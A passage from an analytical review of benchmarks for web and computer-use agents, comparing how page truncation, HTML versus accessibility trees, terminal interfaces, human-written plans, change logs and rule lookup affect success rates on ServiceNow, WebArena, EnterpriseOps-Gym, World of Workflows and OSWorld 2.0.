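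MiniWoB pages are much smaller still. The agent in *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* (2023) used inputs of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens for them, instead of its default 16,000. Drouin and colleagues could give their agents both the HTML and the accessibility tree of a MiniWoB page, even with Llama 3's 8,000-token limit.

On ServiceNow and WebArena, prompts for the 2024 agents left out the HTML because it was too long. The agents received only accessibility trees, not the 40,000 to 500,000 tokens of HTML that later papers often quote. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, measured the average prompt on WorkArena's L1 tasks at 6,720 tokens with the tree and 56,653 with the HTML.

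WebArena's trees are often smaller. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) sorted about 3,600 of them into groups. Three quarters were in a group that averaged 2,170 tokens, and the other groups averaged between 4,300 and 9,800. The analysis left out trees of more than 10,000 tokens. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues warn that a tree can exceed 100,000 tokens and that raw HTML can exceed a million.

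### What a limit leaves of a page

The table shows the largest share of each observation that fits within the context limits Llama 3 and GPT-4o had in 2024. The real shares are somewhat lower because the instructions and the list of actions also take up space.

| Observation | Tokens | Fits in 8,000 | Fits in 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ServiceNow page, HTML | 40,000 | 20% | 100% |
| Average L1 prompt, HTML | 56,653 | 14% | 71% |
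| Largest ServiceNow page, HTML | 500,000 | 2% | 8% |
| Average L1 prompt, tree | 6,720 | 100% | 100% |
| Very large tree | 100,000 | 8% | 40% |

An average does not show which pages are too large for the prompt. *LineRetriever* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, reports that a 10,000-token prompt limit removed 16% of the tree on average at L1, while a 40,000-token limit removed nothing. In the FocusAgent tests, a 5,000-token limit removed 44%. Llama 3's 8,000-token limit is between 5,000 and 10,000, so the model probably lost a substantial part of many pages.

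Almost every page probably fit within GPT-4o's 40,000-token limit. The workflows use the same kinds of page, and 50 steps of recorded reasoning would add only a few thousand tokens. Unless the workflow pages were much larger than those at L1, truncation is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's failures.

When the harness cuts a tree from the end, the agent loses whatever comes last on the page. In one catalog page from the FocusAgent tests, the link to the hardware section was on lines 148 to 163 and the shopping cart on lines 225 to 239, so a cut would remove the cart first, then the link. On a list page, a cut would remove the last rows of the table. That may not matter to an agent that only has to sort the list, but one looking for duplicate expenses could miss a record.

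A run can fail because only a few details are missing from the page. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) took successful L1 runs, deleted details that the model had named as relevant, and searched for the smallest set of deletions that still caused a failure. The 59 sets they found averaged just under two details. Visible text appeared in 31% of the sets, an element's stored value in 22%, and the tag that marks a drop-down menu in 14%.

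### Does truncation cause failures?

In *LineRetriever*, Kerboua and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown that truncation causes tasks to fail. In their own test, GPT-4.1 completed 52.7% of L1 tasks with a 40,000-token limit and 49.1% with a 10,000-token limit, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 5,000-token limit in *FocusAgent* had a clearer effect. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 53.6% to 44.5% at L1 and from 36.5% to 29.1% on WebArena. Each drop is more than twice its standard error. Severe truncation does cause failures, but GPT-4.1 kept about five sixths of its L1 score after losing nearly half of the page text. So the prompt limit is unlikely to be the main reason for Llama 3's low L1 score, and Boisvert and colleagues found no improvement when they allowed it a longer prompt.

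Some newer harnesses handle oversized pages more carefully. The harness in *Building Browser Agents* (2025) limits a tree to 50,000 characters and marks the gap with a note such as "refs 1001-5000 trimmed", so the agent can request the missing range. In the infeasible tasks of 2024, such a note would have helped an agent distinguish a nonexistent field from one the harness had removed. Prompt limits remain common. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) limits the prompt to 26,000 tokens, but its harness replaces the oldest steps with a short summary and always keeps the latest page.

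### Longer pages help strong models

*Read More, Think More*, by Enomoto and colleagues, found that some models do worse with HTML than with the shorter tree, while others don't. If page length were the main obstacle, we would expect all of them to do worse with HTML. The table shows L1 success rates in percent, with the reasoning models at their higher settings.

| Model | Tree | HTML |
|---|---|---|
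| GPT-5.1 | 55.8 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5 | 56.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.4 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2 | 3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from filtering and sorting lists. With HTML, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 39 more of the 60 filtering runs, and GPT-5.1 about 29 more. Every model failed these tasks in 2024. The agents still had only 15 steps, so the step limit cannot have been the only reason for the earlier failures. The tree apparently leaves out something that helps an agent use the filter menu.

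Enomoto and colleagues suggest that the missing information is layout, though they did not test this by removing the layout data. Their HTML recorded which elements lay on top of others, and agents that received it clicked on covered elements less often. The weaker gpt-oss-20b made more errors with HTML, particularly by naming elements that did not exist. Shortening a page can therefore make it less confusing for a weak model but remove information that a strong model needs.

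### Trimming the page with a second model

FocusAgent, which Kerboua and colleagues developed with ServiceNow's research group, tries to keep only the useful parts of the tree. At each step, a smaller model reads the task and the numbered lines of the tree, then lists the ranges to keep. The harness deletes the other lines and notes how many it removed. The main model then chooses an action based on the remaining lines.

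Kerboua and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to select the lines, which removed 61% of the tree at L1. GPT-4.1's success rate was almost unchanged, at 53.2% compared with 53.6% for the full tree, and the cost of all 330 runs fell from $55.60 to $38.10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 56.7% to 52.7% with GPT-4.1 mini as the selector, while the weaker Qwen3-235B improved from 27.0% to 38.2% with GPT-5 mini. Using GPT-4.1 mini as the selector also increased the average step time from 2.5 to 10.1 seconds.

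Deleting lines from the tree caused some of the failures. In one chart task, Claude read the answer from the full tree and finished in one step. When the selector removed the chart's values, Claude spent all 15 steps looking for them on other pages. In other runs, the agent kept scrolling because it could no longer tell from the trimmed tree that the page had not changed.

A pruning program can choose what to keep much faster. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto and colleagues optimized one for ServiceNow's HTML. It kept about a fifth of each page and cut the average step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds, but the agent's success rate fell to 84% of its original level. Trimming mostly saves money or time, and these experiments give little sign that it makes strong models more capable.

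### Reading the page less often

Gaur and Lane (2026), in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, argue that agents fail at long tasks because they reread the whole page at every step, even though a step such as filling in an email field may require only one fact about the page. They believe that the irrelevant text makes agents lose track of their goal and repeat actions, and that a larger context window would not help.

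They propose that a separate model call read the page and return only the relevant elements. The main model plans several actions from this short list. After each action, ordinary software checks for four signals:

- the browser has moved to a new address;
- a new interactive element, such as a menu, has appeared;
- the action has failed;
- the page has changed for a reason unrelated to the agent, such as a cookie notice.

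Without a signal, the agent takes the next planned action without having a model read the page. In one illustration, an agent takes 12 actions to buy headphones, and a model reads the page six times.

The illustration is hypothetical. Gaur and Lane ran no experiments, so the method's benefits and drawbacks have not been measured. They warn that a price can change without triggering a signal, which leaves the agent with outdated information, and that the page-reading model may discard an element the main model needs. They also note that if the agent chooses "Software" instead of "Hardware" and the click works, nothing prompts it to look at the page again.

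Their diagnosis also fits the ServiceNow agents poorly. In the headphones example, the conventional agent fails after three or four full pages accumulate in its prompt, but the 2024 harness showed the agent only the current page. In *Read More, Think More*, including up to nine previous page trees increased GPT-5.1's average prompt from 6,720 to 39,011 tokens, and its L1 score rose from 55.8% to 58.8%. These tasks lasted at most 15 steps, so much longer runs could turn out differently.

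Gaur and Lane also cite AgentFold, an agent that ran out of turns on about 20% of long tasks even though its prompts held only about 7,000 tokens.

OdoBot, a related system from *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026), also saved tokens without improving the success rate. It uses a model of how the application behaves and never sends a full page to the language model. On 45 tasks in Canvas, a platform for managing courses, it succeeded 76.4% of the time. Agent-E, a conventional web agent, succeeded 85.3% of the time but used 77% more tokens.

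### Using commands instead of pages

Removing pages is a more direct way to test their role. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, gave the same models three ways to do the same work. The web agent used a browser. The tool agent chose from ready-made functions such as listing or updating records. The terminal agent, called StarShell, wrote commands and short programs to read and change records directly through the platform's programming interface (API).

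Of the 729 tasks, 330 were on ServiceNow and adapted from L1. Another 192 came from WebArena and used GitLab, a software development platform. The researchers wrote the remaining 207 for ERPNext, which companies use to manage orders, stock and accounts. The table gives success rates in percent across all three platforms, with the average cost per task.

| Model | Tool agent | Web agent | Terminal agent |
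|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2 ($0.58) | 79.9 ($3.97) | 78.7 ($1.22) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9 ($0.51) | 72.2 ($3.29) | 72.7 ($0.56) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8 ($0.23) | 73.4 ($0.43) | 73.5 ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 ($0.11) | 68.9 ($0.69) | 77.5 ($0.09) |

For three of the four models, removing the pages changed the overall success rate by about a point or less. It mainly made the work cheaper. On ServiceNow alone, the terminal agent's lead was small with the two Claude models but reached 8 points with GPT-5.4 and 16 with Gemini, so pages may still have been an obstacle for some models.

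Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55 ServiceNow tasks from the terminal that it failed in the browser, and 51 in the browser that it failed from the terminal. Choosing the better interface for each task in hindsight would have raised the success rate from the terminal agent's 73.6% to 89.1%. Part of this gain may be luck, since two runs of the same agent would also succeed on somewhat different tasks.

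The tool agents did badly because their functions did not cover the work. One agent with 83 functions found an iPad Pro in ServiceNow's catalog but had no function for ordering it, so it created a support ticket and failed. When Bechard and colleagues replaced a set like this with one general function for calling the API, most of the gap to the terminal agent disappeared.

Low L1 scores from one setup can understate what a model can do in a browser. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.4% of the ServiceNow tasks as Bechard and colleagues' web agent. In the 15-step tests, it completed 52.4% when it read pages as trees and 67.0% when it read them as HTML. The harness, scoring and step limits all differed, so these scores do not isolate the cause of the gap.

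### Systems without a usable programming interface

Many companies use software whose API is incomplete or missing, so a terminal agent may be unable to do the work. Bechard and colleagues chose platforms with extensive APIs and public documentation but still found gaps. In ServiceNow, an administrator can impersonate another user to investigate a problem. The terminal agent sent an impersonation request that appeared to succeed but had no effect, because the function depends on data stored in the browser. It failed all ten impersonation tasks, while a web agent needs two clicks.

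Charts are a milder case because a terminal agent can usually recalculate their values from the underlying records, although rounding or display rules may change the result. The web agent can read the displayed values but was no more successful on the 40 chart tasks. The terminal agent's clearest gap is in ServiceNow's visual workflow editor, because ServiceNow's public API has no reliable way to create these workflows. The benchmark has no tasks that require the editor.

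An agent with both a browser and a terminal can cover some of these gaps. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 83.0% of the ServiceNow tasks at $2.57 each, the best result on that platform. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it did no better than the browser-only or terminal-only agent and cost about four times as much as the terminal-only one. It used the browser for 82% of its calls, even for filtering, which needed only a few API requests.

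Companies can't use terminal agents everywhere, but this objection doesn't affect the comparison on platforms that offer both interfaces. Where there is no usable API, companies can still use a web agent, and the results suggest that it need not be much less accurate on short tasks. Bechard and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tasks take only a few API calls and involve a single system.

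### Office work through tools

Office work could itself be difficult for agents, whichever interface they use. WorkBench tests this with 690 short tasks involving email, calendars, customer records, website statistics and project boards. Agents read and change the data through 26 functions instead of web pages. Software checks the final state of the data, so agents can use any sequence of actions that produces the correct result.

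The best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks. In June 2026, *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models with a limit of 20 steps. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7%, GPT-5 84.3% and GPT-4o 69.0%. Some of the improvement since 2024 came from correcting faulty tasks and replacing a harness that had caused many formatting errors. The corrections alone raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57%.

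GPT-4o's result shows that it could handle much of the content of office work, such as finding a customer or booking a meeting. The subject matter alone is therefore unlikely to explain why it completed only 3.0% of the L2 workflows on ServiceNow in mid-2024. However, WorkBench is simpler than a real office, with only 500 emails and 300 calendar events. Its tasks have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

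WorkBench tasks are also shorter, so the difference between 69.0% and 3.0% does not show how much of the difficulty comes from the pages. One function call can create a calendar event, while doing so on a web page may take a dozen clicks and entries. GPT-5 beats GPT-4o by 15 points on WorkBench but by about 61 on L2. The L2 workflows evidently test something that WorkBench hardly tests, which could be using pages, completing longer tasks, or both.

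An agent that scores nearly perfectly on short tasks can still fail at long ones. By the compounding formula, an agent with a 97.7% success rate would complete 20 short tasks in a row only 63% of the time.

Agents that work without the web page can still miss information they need, as they can when a page is truncated. Most WorkBench search functions return at most five results and state this limit in their description. One of the remaining errors occurs when a model receives exactly five calendar events, assumes there are no others and answers from incomplete data.

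Researchers could separate the effect of reading pages from that of task length by giving the same L2 workflows to a web agent and a terminal agent. Bechard and colleagues leave such longer tasks to future work.

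## Planning: what changes when agents are given a plan or shown hidden side effects

If agents fail at long tasks because they plan badly, a correct plan should help them a lot. *ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gave agents plans written by people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on customer service tasks rose from 16.7% to 55.7%. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a rival explanation, that agents choose badly because they cannot see everything their actions change. When Sonnet 4.5 could see a record of every database change, the share of tasks it completed without breaking a rule rose from 4% to 30%. Agents still failed many tasks in both experiments.

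The ServiceNow workflows offer a rough version of the plan test, because L2 agents receive a list of steps while L3 agents receive only a ticket. GPT-5 did far better on L2, but L3 also requires more memory and extra actions. A cleaner test would put the ticket and the company's instructions into every L3 prompt and withhold only the list of steps.

### EnterpriseOps-Gym

Malay and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of planning by giving agents a plan while keeping the task and its rules the same. Their benchmark, EnterpriseOps-Gym, has 1,150 tasks in eight areas: customer service, IT service, human resources (HR), email, calendars, team chat, file storage, and work that spans several of these. Agents call functions instead of using a browser, so trouble with web pages cannot affect the scores. The simulated company has 164 database tables and 512 functions. Experts needed about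 nine function calls per task on average and 34 for the longest. Software checks an average of 5.3 database conditions per task, and a run succeeds only if it meets all of them.

Many prompts also contain company rules that the agent has to apply without a reminder. In one customer service task, the agent must attach a help article to a case and assign the case to a colleague in a certain group. The article is retired and the group does not exist yet, so the agent first has to republish the article and create the group. The rules also require the case to move to "pending" once it has an article. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did everything except move the case to "pending", and it failed the task because of that one missing value.

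Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average score, 37.4%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 31.9% and GPT-5.2 with 31.8%. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, completed 13.7%. The best scores in email, chat and file storage were a little over 50%, but no model completed more than 28.5% of the IT service tasks.

Choosing among functions was not the main difficulty. The agents normally received only the functions that a task required, and adding as many as 15 irrelevant ones did not lower Sonnet 4.5's average score.

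Longer tasks were harder, but success rates fell less than they would if errors compounded with each call. The commercial models' average success rate fell from about 35% on tasks that took experts four calls to just under 20% on tasks that took 16. With a constant error rate per call, a 35% success rate after four calls would fall to 1.5% after 16. Unless the individual calls in long tasks are easier, much of the difficulty must come from something also present in short tasks.

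### Plans written by people

The plan experiment used the three areas with the strictest procedures. A plan describes the steps in ordinary language and explains how the rules affect their order. The agent still has to choose the function calls and fill in their values. The table gives success rates in percent with no plan, a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a plan written by a person, in that order.

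| Model | Customer service | IT service | HR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 / 27.4 / 55.7 | 17.6 / 22.2 / 33.3 | 21.6 / 30.4 / 56.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 7.1 / 19.6 / 42.2 | 12.2 / 18.1 / 29.1 | 8.2 / 17.2 / 34.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.4 / 15.2 / 33.9 | 6.7 / 11.7 / 20.9 | 7.6 / 17.9 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.8 / 16.8 / 37.2 | 5.6 / 12.2 / 23.3 | 7.1 / 19.6 / 36.4 |

Human-written plans helped every model in every area. Malay and colleagues report gains of 14 to 35 points, but that range covers only the three weaker models. Sonnet 4.5 gained 16 to 39 points.

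The researchers conclude that planning is the main bottleneck and that even small models can carry out a good plan. Qwen3-4B's results partly support this, since it did better than the larger Qwen3-30B when both had human plans. But its success rate on customer service tasks was still 18 percentage points below Sonnet 4.5's when both had human plans, and the gap should have been smaller if all the models could easily carry out a plan. Even with human plans, Sonnet 4.5 failed 44% of the customer service tasks and two thirds of the IT service tasks.

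Some of the reported errors occur within a single step, where a general plan might not prevent them. In one IT service task, Sonnet 4.5 had to write a draft article and link it to incident INC0000004. Two companies in the database had an incident with that number. Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first search result, although the result's description, status and assigned employee all contradicted the request. It also left the new article's status at the default, "published", instead of changing it to "draft".

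An HR task shows bad planning more clearly. Sonnet 4.5 had to "wrap up" an employee's case and add a survey. The rules required it to deactivate two open tasks, approve the request and close the case. It found the right records and created the survey, but it never closed the case. It treated the wrap-up as something the employee would do later by filling in the survey.

### What else a human plan may provide

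The people who wrote the plans also carried out the tasks in the simulated company, so they could know that an article was retired or that a group did not exist. An agent whose plan includes "create the group" no longer has to discover that the group is missing or decide what to do about it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better information rather than better planning.

This could also explain part of the difference between human plans and Claude's. Claude worked from the request and the company's rules, apparently before anyone had looked up the records. Researchers could separate the two benefits by asking people to write plans without access to the database, but Malay and colleagues did not run this comparison.

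Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5 to 11 points higher when it wrote a plan and then followed it, without human help. Evidently, the model could plan somewhat better than it did when it started acting immediately. Extra reasoning also helped gpt-oss-120b, whose customer service score rose from 1.1% to 16.3% when the researchers raised its reasoning setting from low to high. Its score on IT service tasks, however, was 6.1% at both the medium and high settings.

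### Separate planners and executors

Some designs use one agent to plan and another to act. In *Reason-Plan-ReAct* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2026), a planner breaks a question into smaller ones and sends them to an executor one at a time. The executor calls the necessary tools and returns an answer. The planner then chooses the next question or changes its approach. The planner never sees the executor's failed calls, which keeps its prompt short.

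Molinari and Ciravegna presented this as a design for enterprise work but tested it on ToolQA, a collection of questions that an agent answers by searching databases and documents or running code. The agent does not have to change any records. On the hard questions, the average accuracy of the four larger models changed as follows, in percent:

| Subject | One agent | Planner and executor |
|---|---|---|
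| Coffee data | 8 | 27 |
| Scientific papers | 13 | 19 |
| Airbnb listings | 22 | 26 |
| Flights | 13 | 10 |
| Yelp reviews | 40 | 25 |

The average over the five subjects rose only from 19% to 21%, and on the easy questions it fell from 47% to 46%. The three hard sets that improved were the ones whose subjects had no worked examples in the prompt. This suggests that a separate planner helps with unfamiliar questions, but the easy sets do not follow the same pattern.

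The single agent had 20 steps, while the pair could take up to 100. To check whether this mattered, Molinari and Ciravegna reran the single agent using gpt-oss-20b with 100 steps on questions where it had run out of steps but the pair had succeeded. Its accuracy rose by only 4.8% on average, so the step limit explains little of the difference for this model.

Prompt length may explain more of the ToolQA scores. When a tool returned a large result, the executor saw only the first 100 tokens and could analyze the rest with code. Keeping bulky data out of the prompt also helped the LOCA-bench agents, which had no separate planner. The ToolQA scores alone cannot show how much of the benefit came from shorter prompts and how much from better planning.

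EnterpriseOps-Gym is a better test of whether such designs work for office tasks. A planner that wrote the whole plan in advance helped Sonnet 4.5, but the benefit mostly disappeared when the system also split the plan into subtasks and gave each to a separate agent. Success rates with subtasks were 16.2% in customer service, 20.0% in IT service and 18.5% in HR. In customer service and HR, Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with no plan. Malay and colleagues say this is because each step depends on earlier changes to the database. Reason-Plan-ReAct also passes subtasks to an executor, so its small gains on questions may not carry over to office work, although its planner can adjust after every answer.

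### Side effects that agents do not see

A good plan also depends on knowing what each action will do. Companies add business rules to ServiceNow. These are small programs that run when someone creates or changes a record. One rule's changes can trigger another rule, but the reply to the original action may show only that it succeeded.

Gupta and colleagues at Skyfall AI built World of Workflows to test how agents handle this hidden state. It runs on a free developer copy of ServiceNow with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 longer automated processes. Agents can call 108 functions but have no browser. The 50 tasks that an agent has to carry out come from ten templates and take 13 actions on average. Each task includes a company rule that the platform does not enforce.

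In one example, an agent assigns two assets, such as computers, to an employee who already has three and who at first has the clearance for both. After the first assignment, an automatic process lowers the employee's clearance by one level because they now have more than three assets. A second process then removes any assets that require the old level. The agent gets two successful replies and no sign that the second assignment broke the rule against giving people assets above their clearance.

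Another rule forbids giving an employee the same role as their manager. To follow it, the agent has to look up the manager and compare their roles, which takes data from three database tables. The function would report success even if the roles conflicted. Unlike the drop in clearance, this conflict exists before the agent acts, so an agent that makes the right checks can avoid it without predicting side effects.

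The researchers ran the tasks once with ordinary function replies and once with a log that also listed every change to the relevant database tables, with the old and new values. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed and the percentage completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Completed, ordinary replies | Without a violation | Completed, change log | Without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
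| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 4 | 58 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 6 | 42 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 8 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 2 | 32 | 14 |

With ordinary replies, agents committed a violation in most of the tasks they completed. The log helped all four models, but only Sonnet 4.5's improvement, from two to 15 tasks without a violation, is clearly too large to be chance. GPT-5.1 went from one task to seven. The log also roughly doubled Sonnet 4.5's average cost per task, from $1.79 to $3.60.

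Each task description already gave these agents the steps in order, but it did not include the side effects, and following the steps could lead to a violation. Such a list is therefore much less useful than the human-written plans in EnterpriseOps-Gym, which take the rules into account.

Hidden side effects are unlikely to explain much of the gap in agents' performance between MiniWoB and the 2024 ServiceNow workflows. Gupta and colleagues note that agents could complete most tasks in earlier benchmarks using only what they observed. Such effects matter more in a working company, where an agent can appear to finish a task while undoing something else.

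### Failures that remain with the full log

Even with the log, the best model failed or broke a rule in 70% of the tasks. Gupta and colleagues found that agents lost track of the current state as changes accumulated. A process sometimes reversed an agent's finished work, and the agent still treated it as done. Agents also generally did not try to undo violations. Some failures had simpler causes, such as the Claude models misusing functions or giving answers in the wrong format.

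The log's length may be part of the problem. One example lists 88 changes across four tables for a single action. In a separate test, models read records of finished runs and had to name the broken rule and the action responsible. When a run contained one violation, they identified it 70% to 80% of the time with the log, compared with 10% to 20% with ordinary replies. They had much more trouble when a run contained several violations. Those records were twice as long, averaging 109,000 tokens, but the cases were also more complicated.

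The agent also sees a log only after it acts. Before assigning another asset, it can learn from the log that the employee's clearance has fallen, but the log does not contain the rule that caused the drop. To avoid the first unwanted change, the agent has to know the rule or predict its effect.

### Looking up the rules

Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents need a world model, an internal model of how the system will respond to each action. Nair, Bechard and colleagues reply in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) that an agent can often read the rules instead. ServiceNow stores business rules as records, and administrators can change them at any time. A model trained on one company's system may therefore predict the wrong effects in another.

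Nair and colleagues tested this by asking models to predict the database changes that an action would cause. The score is the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of distinct changes that were either predicted or actually occurred. For example, if a model predicts 22 changes, 15 of them correctly, and 44 actually occur, there are 51 distinct changes and the score is 15/51, or 29%.

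The CascadeBench benchmark uses invented business systems so that models cannot rely on remembered table structures. The table shows overlap scores (%) for models given no rules, a tool for looking up the rules, or all relevant rules in the prompt.

| Model | No rules | Looks up rules | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.8 | 32.1 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9 | 32.0 | 40.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4 | 31.2 | 41.4 |
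| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 | 38.2 |

Looking up the rules gave the models about 70% of the benefit of having them in the prompt. Training was less dependable. A version of Gemma trained on recorded changes scored 91.6% on systems similar to those in its training data, but on CascadeBench it scored only about 41% with the rules supplied and 12.2% without them.

The benefit of looking up rules was smaller on the ServiceNow system from World of Workflows. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 39.5% to 44.8% when predicting the effects of one action, and from 10.5% to 19.9% over five actions. The method also requires permission to read the rules, which companies may not give an agent.

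Scores were low even with all the rules supplied, which points to a further difficulty. Nair and colleagues examined two predictions in detail, one of them the 22-change example. In that case, marking an invoice as fully matched set off six rules, which affected orders, payments and approval requests. The model followed the first two rules well but missed most of the later effects. It left out new records and, when a rule changed several records in a table, predicted a change to only one. In the other case, it found 85% of the changes caused by early rules but only 4% of those caused by later ones. The model had all the rules, so missing information did not cause these errors, but two cases cannot establish how common they are.

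Nair and colleagues measured predictions, not completed tasks, so their results do not show how much reading the rules would help an agent complete tasks. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) gives newer completion scores for World of Workflows. In an ordinary harness, GPT-5.6-Terra scored 55% on what appears to be task completion and 35% on what appears to be completion without violations. With a specialized harness, it scored 65% on both. The much cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash matched GPT-5.6-Terra's scores in the ordinary harness and reached 80% and 75% with the specialized one. All the scores are multiples of five, which suggests a test of only about 20 tasks, so they may not be comparable with the earlier results. Still, the improvements suggest that failures with hidden side effects depend partly on the harness.

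### How many failures each intervention prevents

Human plans prevented a little under half of Sonnet 4.5's failures in customer service and HR, but about a fifth in IT service. When rule violations count as failures, the change log in World of Workflows prevented 27% of the same model's failures and between 7% and 12% of the other three models' failures. The tasks differ too much to add these effects or to say whether planning or hidden side effects are the larger problem. Nobody has yet tested agents on the same tasks with a rule-aware plan, with a change log, and with both.

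Agents in both benchmarks also had trouble recognizing that a task was impossible. EnterpriseOps-Gym has 30 such tasks, and the best model refused 53.9% of them without making unwanted changes. In World of Workflows, no model identified the impossible tasks, although the prompt included an instruction to report them. Giving agents a correct plan cannot solve this problem, because no correct plan exists for an impossible task.

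## OSWorld 2.0: high scores on short tasks, low scores on hour-long ones

Much stronger models show the same drop between short and long tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks that take a person about two minutes. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and the best Opus 5 run on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* completed 44.3% of the tasks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the short tasks and 20.6% on the long ones, so Opus 5 more than doubled the score on long tasks without improving on short ones. Similarly, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored nearly the same on MiniWoB but very differently on the ServiceNow workflows.

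Both OSWorld benchmarks cover desktop software as well as web pages. Agents see screenshots of the whole desktop and control it with the mouse and keyboard or with code. Low scores can come from trouble with a video editor or drawing program, which the ServiceNow tasks do not involve.

### From two-minute tasks to 1.6-hour workflows

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released OSWorld in April 2024. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the corrected version that the lab published in July 2025. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 361 tasks, about 8% of which are impossible by design. Software checks only the computer's final state, so an agent can take any route to it. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* shows that by August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the top agent 90.2%.

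Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *OSWORLD 2.0* that such scores overstate what agents can do, because the tasks are short and rarely involve more than one or two applications. Their new benchmark has 108 longer workflows, which use 2.44 applications or services on average, compared with 1.35 in the original. To keep conditions the same on every run, they host their own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. The desktop programs include spreadsheets, video editors and music notation software.

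In-house annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning the software from tutorials and documentation. Two people completed each task to confirm it was possible. The steps in a task depend on one another, unlike in HORIZON's long web tasks, which join separate requests. Over 40% of the tasks come from research, education and creative production, so office administration is only a small part of the benchmark.

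Some workflows change while the agent is working, because the harness sends a new email or chat message. In others, the records are incomplete or contradictory, and the agent has to ask the user. A language model plays this user and answers only from a fixed set of facts.

### An expense claim from start to finish

In one task, the user asks the agent to submit a reimbursement claim in a system called ExpenseFlow. The company's guidelines are already open on the screen. The agent has to read them to learn which account codes to use and which documents to upload, then navigate an old-fashioned web form.

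The form requires employee details that the user has not provided. The agent can find them in an earlier expense report. Receipts and electronic tickets for the expenses are in the user's email, and travel charges are in the bank account. The agent has to match these records and pick out the correct amount from cluttered receipts.

During this work, a new email arrives that affects the claim. An agent that read the inbox only once, at the start, will miss it. One that notices it has to revise its plan and recheck the entries it has already made. The agent then gathers the supporting documents and finds an inconsistency that it cannot resolve from the records. It should ask the user, use the answer to correct the claim, review the form and submit it.

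Filling in each field is easier than finding out what belongs there and whether that information is still correct. But few tasks include every difficulty in this example. The environment changes in only ten of the 108 tasks, and the agent needs to consult the user in only six. An agent that failed all of those tasks and completed the rest would still score at least 85%, so these two features cannot explain most of the failures.

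### Complete and partial scores

Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints each, such as the correct amount on a form. Software checks most of them, and a language model judges the rest, which make up 11.53% of the total score. Yuan and colleagues report the completion rate, which is the share of tasks in which the agent met every checkpoint, and the partial score, which is the average share of checkpoint credit it earned.

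The table combines results from Yuan and colleagues with newer ones from Snorkel AI's leaderboard, all with a limit of 500 steps. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the average credit an agent earned on tasks it did not complete.

| Model | Completed (%) | Partial score (%) | Credit on uncompleted tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3 | 77.7 | 60 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3 | 69.6 | 50 |
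| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3 | 62.7 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 | 36 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6 | 22.3 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8 | 21.5 | 19 |

The top score, 44.33%, is uncertain. Snorkel AI lists a second Opus 5 result at the same reasoning setting, with 31.4% of tasks completed, and does not explain the difference. The two results may come from different releases of the benchmark. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, warns that the June and August 2026 releases differ in their tasks and grading. A single run on all 108 tasks also cannot produce a score of 44.33%, but 43 successes in 97 tasks would. If the run left out 11 tasks and Opus 5 would have failed them all, its completion rate would be 39.8%.

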